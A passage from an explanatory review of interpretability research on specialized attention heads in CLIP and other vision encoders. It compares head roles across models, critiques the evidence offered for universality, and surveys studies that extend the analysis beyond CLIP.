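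Gentile and colleagues compared roles by applying SITH, their method for reading concepts from the weights, to more models. They found a colour head in ViT-B/32 (L11.H2) and another in ViT-H/14 (L31.H13), to match L23.H8 in ViT-L/14. ViT-H/14 also has heads for people, letters and locations. They found heads for numbers and locations in MobileCLIP-L/14, which has a different architecture and training procedure. (Their text gives the location head of ViT-L/14 as L23.H2, but their table has L22.H2, which agrees with the TextSpan lists.)

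They take these matches as support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features from similar data. They consider specialized heads a fundamental property of such models, whatever their size, design or training method.

The examples make it very plausible that several properties regularly get their own head. MobileCLIP's number head is an especially clear example. It has directions for 8, for 12 and 16, and for 32, and the matching images contain those numerals. But the researchers picked the heads by hand and don't count how many heads in one model have a counterpart in another. With 48 to 64 late heads per model and only a few broad themes, one could find some matches even if most roles differed.

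Heads that share a label can also differ between models. The five strongest writing directions of the colour head in ViT-L/14 are all for hues such as red and purple. In ViT-B/32, the first three are black, grey and white, and only the last two involve brighter colours. ViT-L/14 has a separate head, L22.H11, whose descriptions are mostly of greys and black-and-white. Perhaps the smaller model combines in one head what the larger one divides among several. That would be an effect of size that a count of consistent heads would miss, but two heads are too few to establish it.

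Basile and colleagues find that models largely agree on which datasets resemble ImageNet. For each model, they took the similarity scores described earlier, between ImageNet and 13 other datasets, and averaged them over all the heads. The resulting 13 numbers per model have a correlation of 0.97 between models. Averaging discards all information about individual heads, so two models could reach a correlation of 1 even if their heads had no roles in common.

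Comparing roles properly would require matching the heads first. Head contributions can't be compared directly across models because each model has a different shared space, but one can compare which images each head represents similarly. For a fixed set of images, one would compute the similarity between each head's contributions for every pair of images, then match each head to the one in the other model with the most similar pattern. Comparing the matches with those from an untrained model would show how many are better than chance. This method uses no text, so neither the pool nor ChatGPT's labels could affect the result.

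### Beyond CLIP

All six models compared follow the original CLIP design from 2021. There seems to be no published TextSpan study of SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, so the claims about size and data have not been tested on that model. Research on other encoders gives some idea of how far specialization extends.

Basile and colleagues also tested BLIP, a model that learns to write captions as well as match them to images, by keeping only 5% of its heads. The heads that did best on labelled images averaged 61% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 59% for the whole model and 28% for randomly chosen heads. The large CLIP models show a similar pattern, so a few heads can provide most of what a task needs under a different training objective too.

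*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), extends text labels to encoders trained without captions, such as DeiT and DINO. It splits the final representation into contributions from the model's components, as in CLIP, and then learns a linear map from these contributions into CLIP's space, where it can compare them with sentences. It also replaces the single label with a score that ranks components by their importance for a given feature. The linear map could introduce error, because a label might partly reflect how CLIP organizes images.

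The most recent evidence comes from the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures whether a head consistently favours the objects in an image or the background. Its score is based on the probability that the head gives more attention to a random object patch than to a random background patch. The score runs from 0.5 for no preference to 1 for perfect separation of objects from background, whichever the head favours.

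The type of attention an encoder used affected its specialization score in a controlled pair with matched training. The encoder whose heads could attend to the whole image scored 0.606, and the one whose heads could attend only within limited blocks scored 0.577. The size of the attached language model made almost no difference. The score of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder changed by less than 0.002 when the language model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, although the encoder stayed the same size. The score measures where a head attends, not whether it passes on colour, shape or number.
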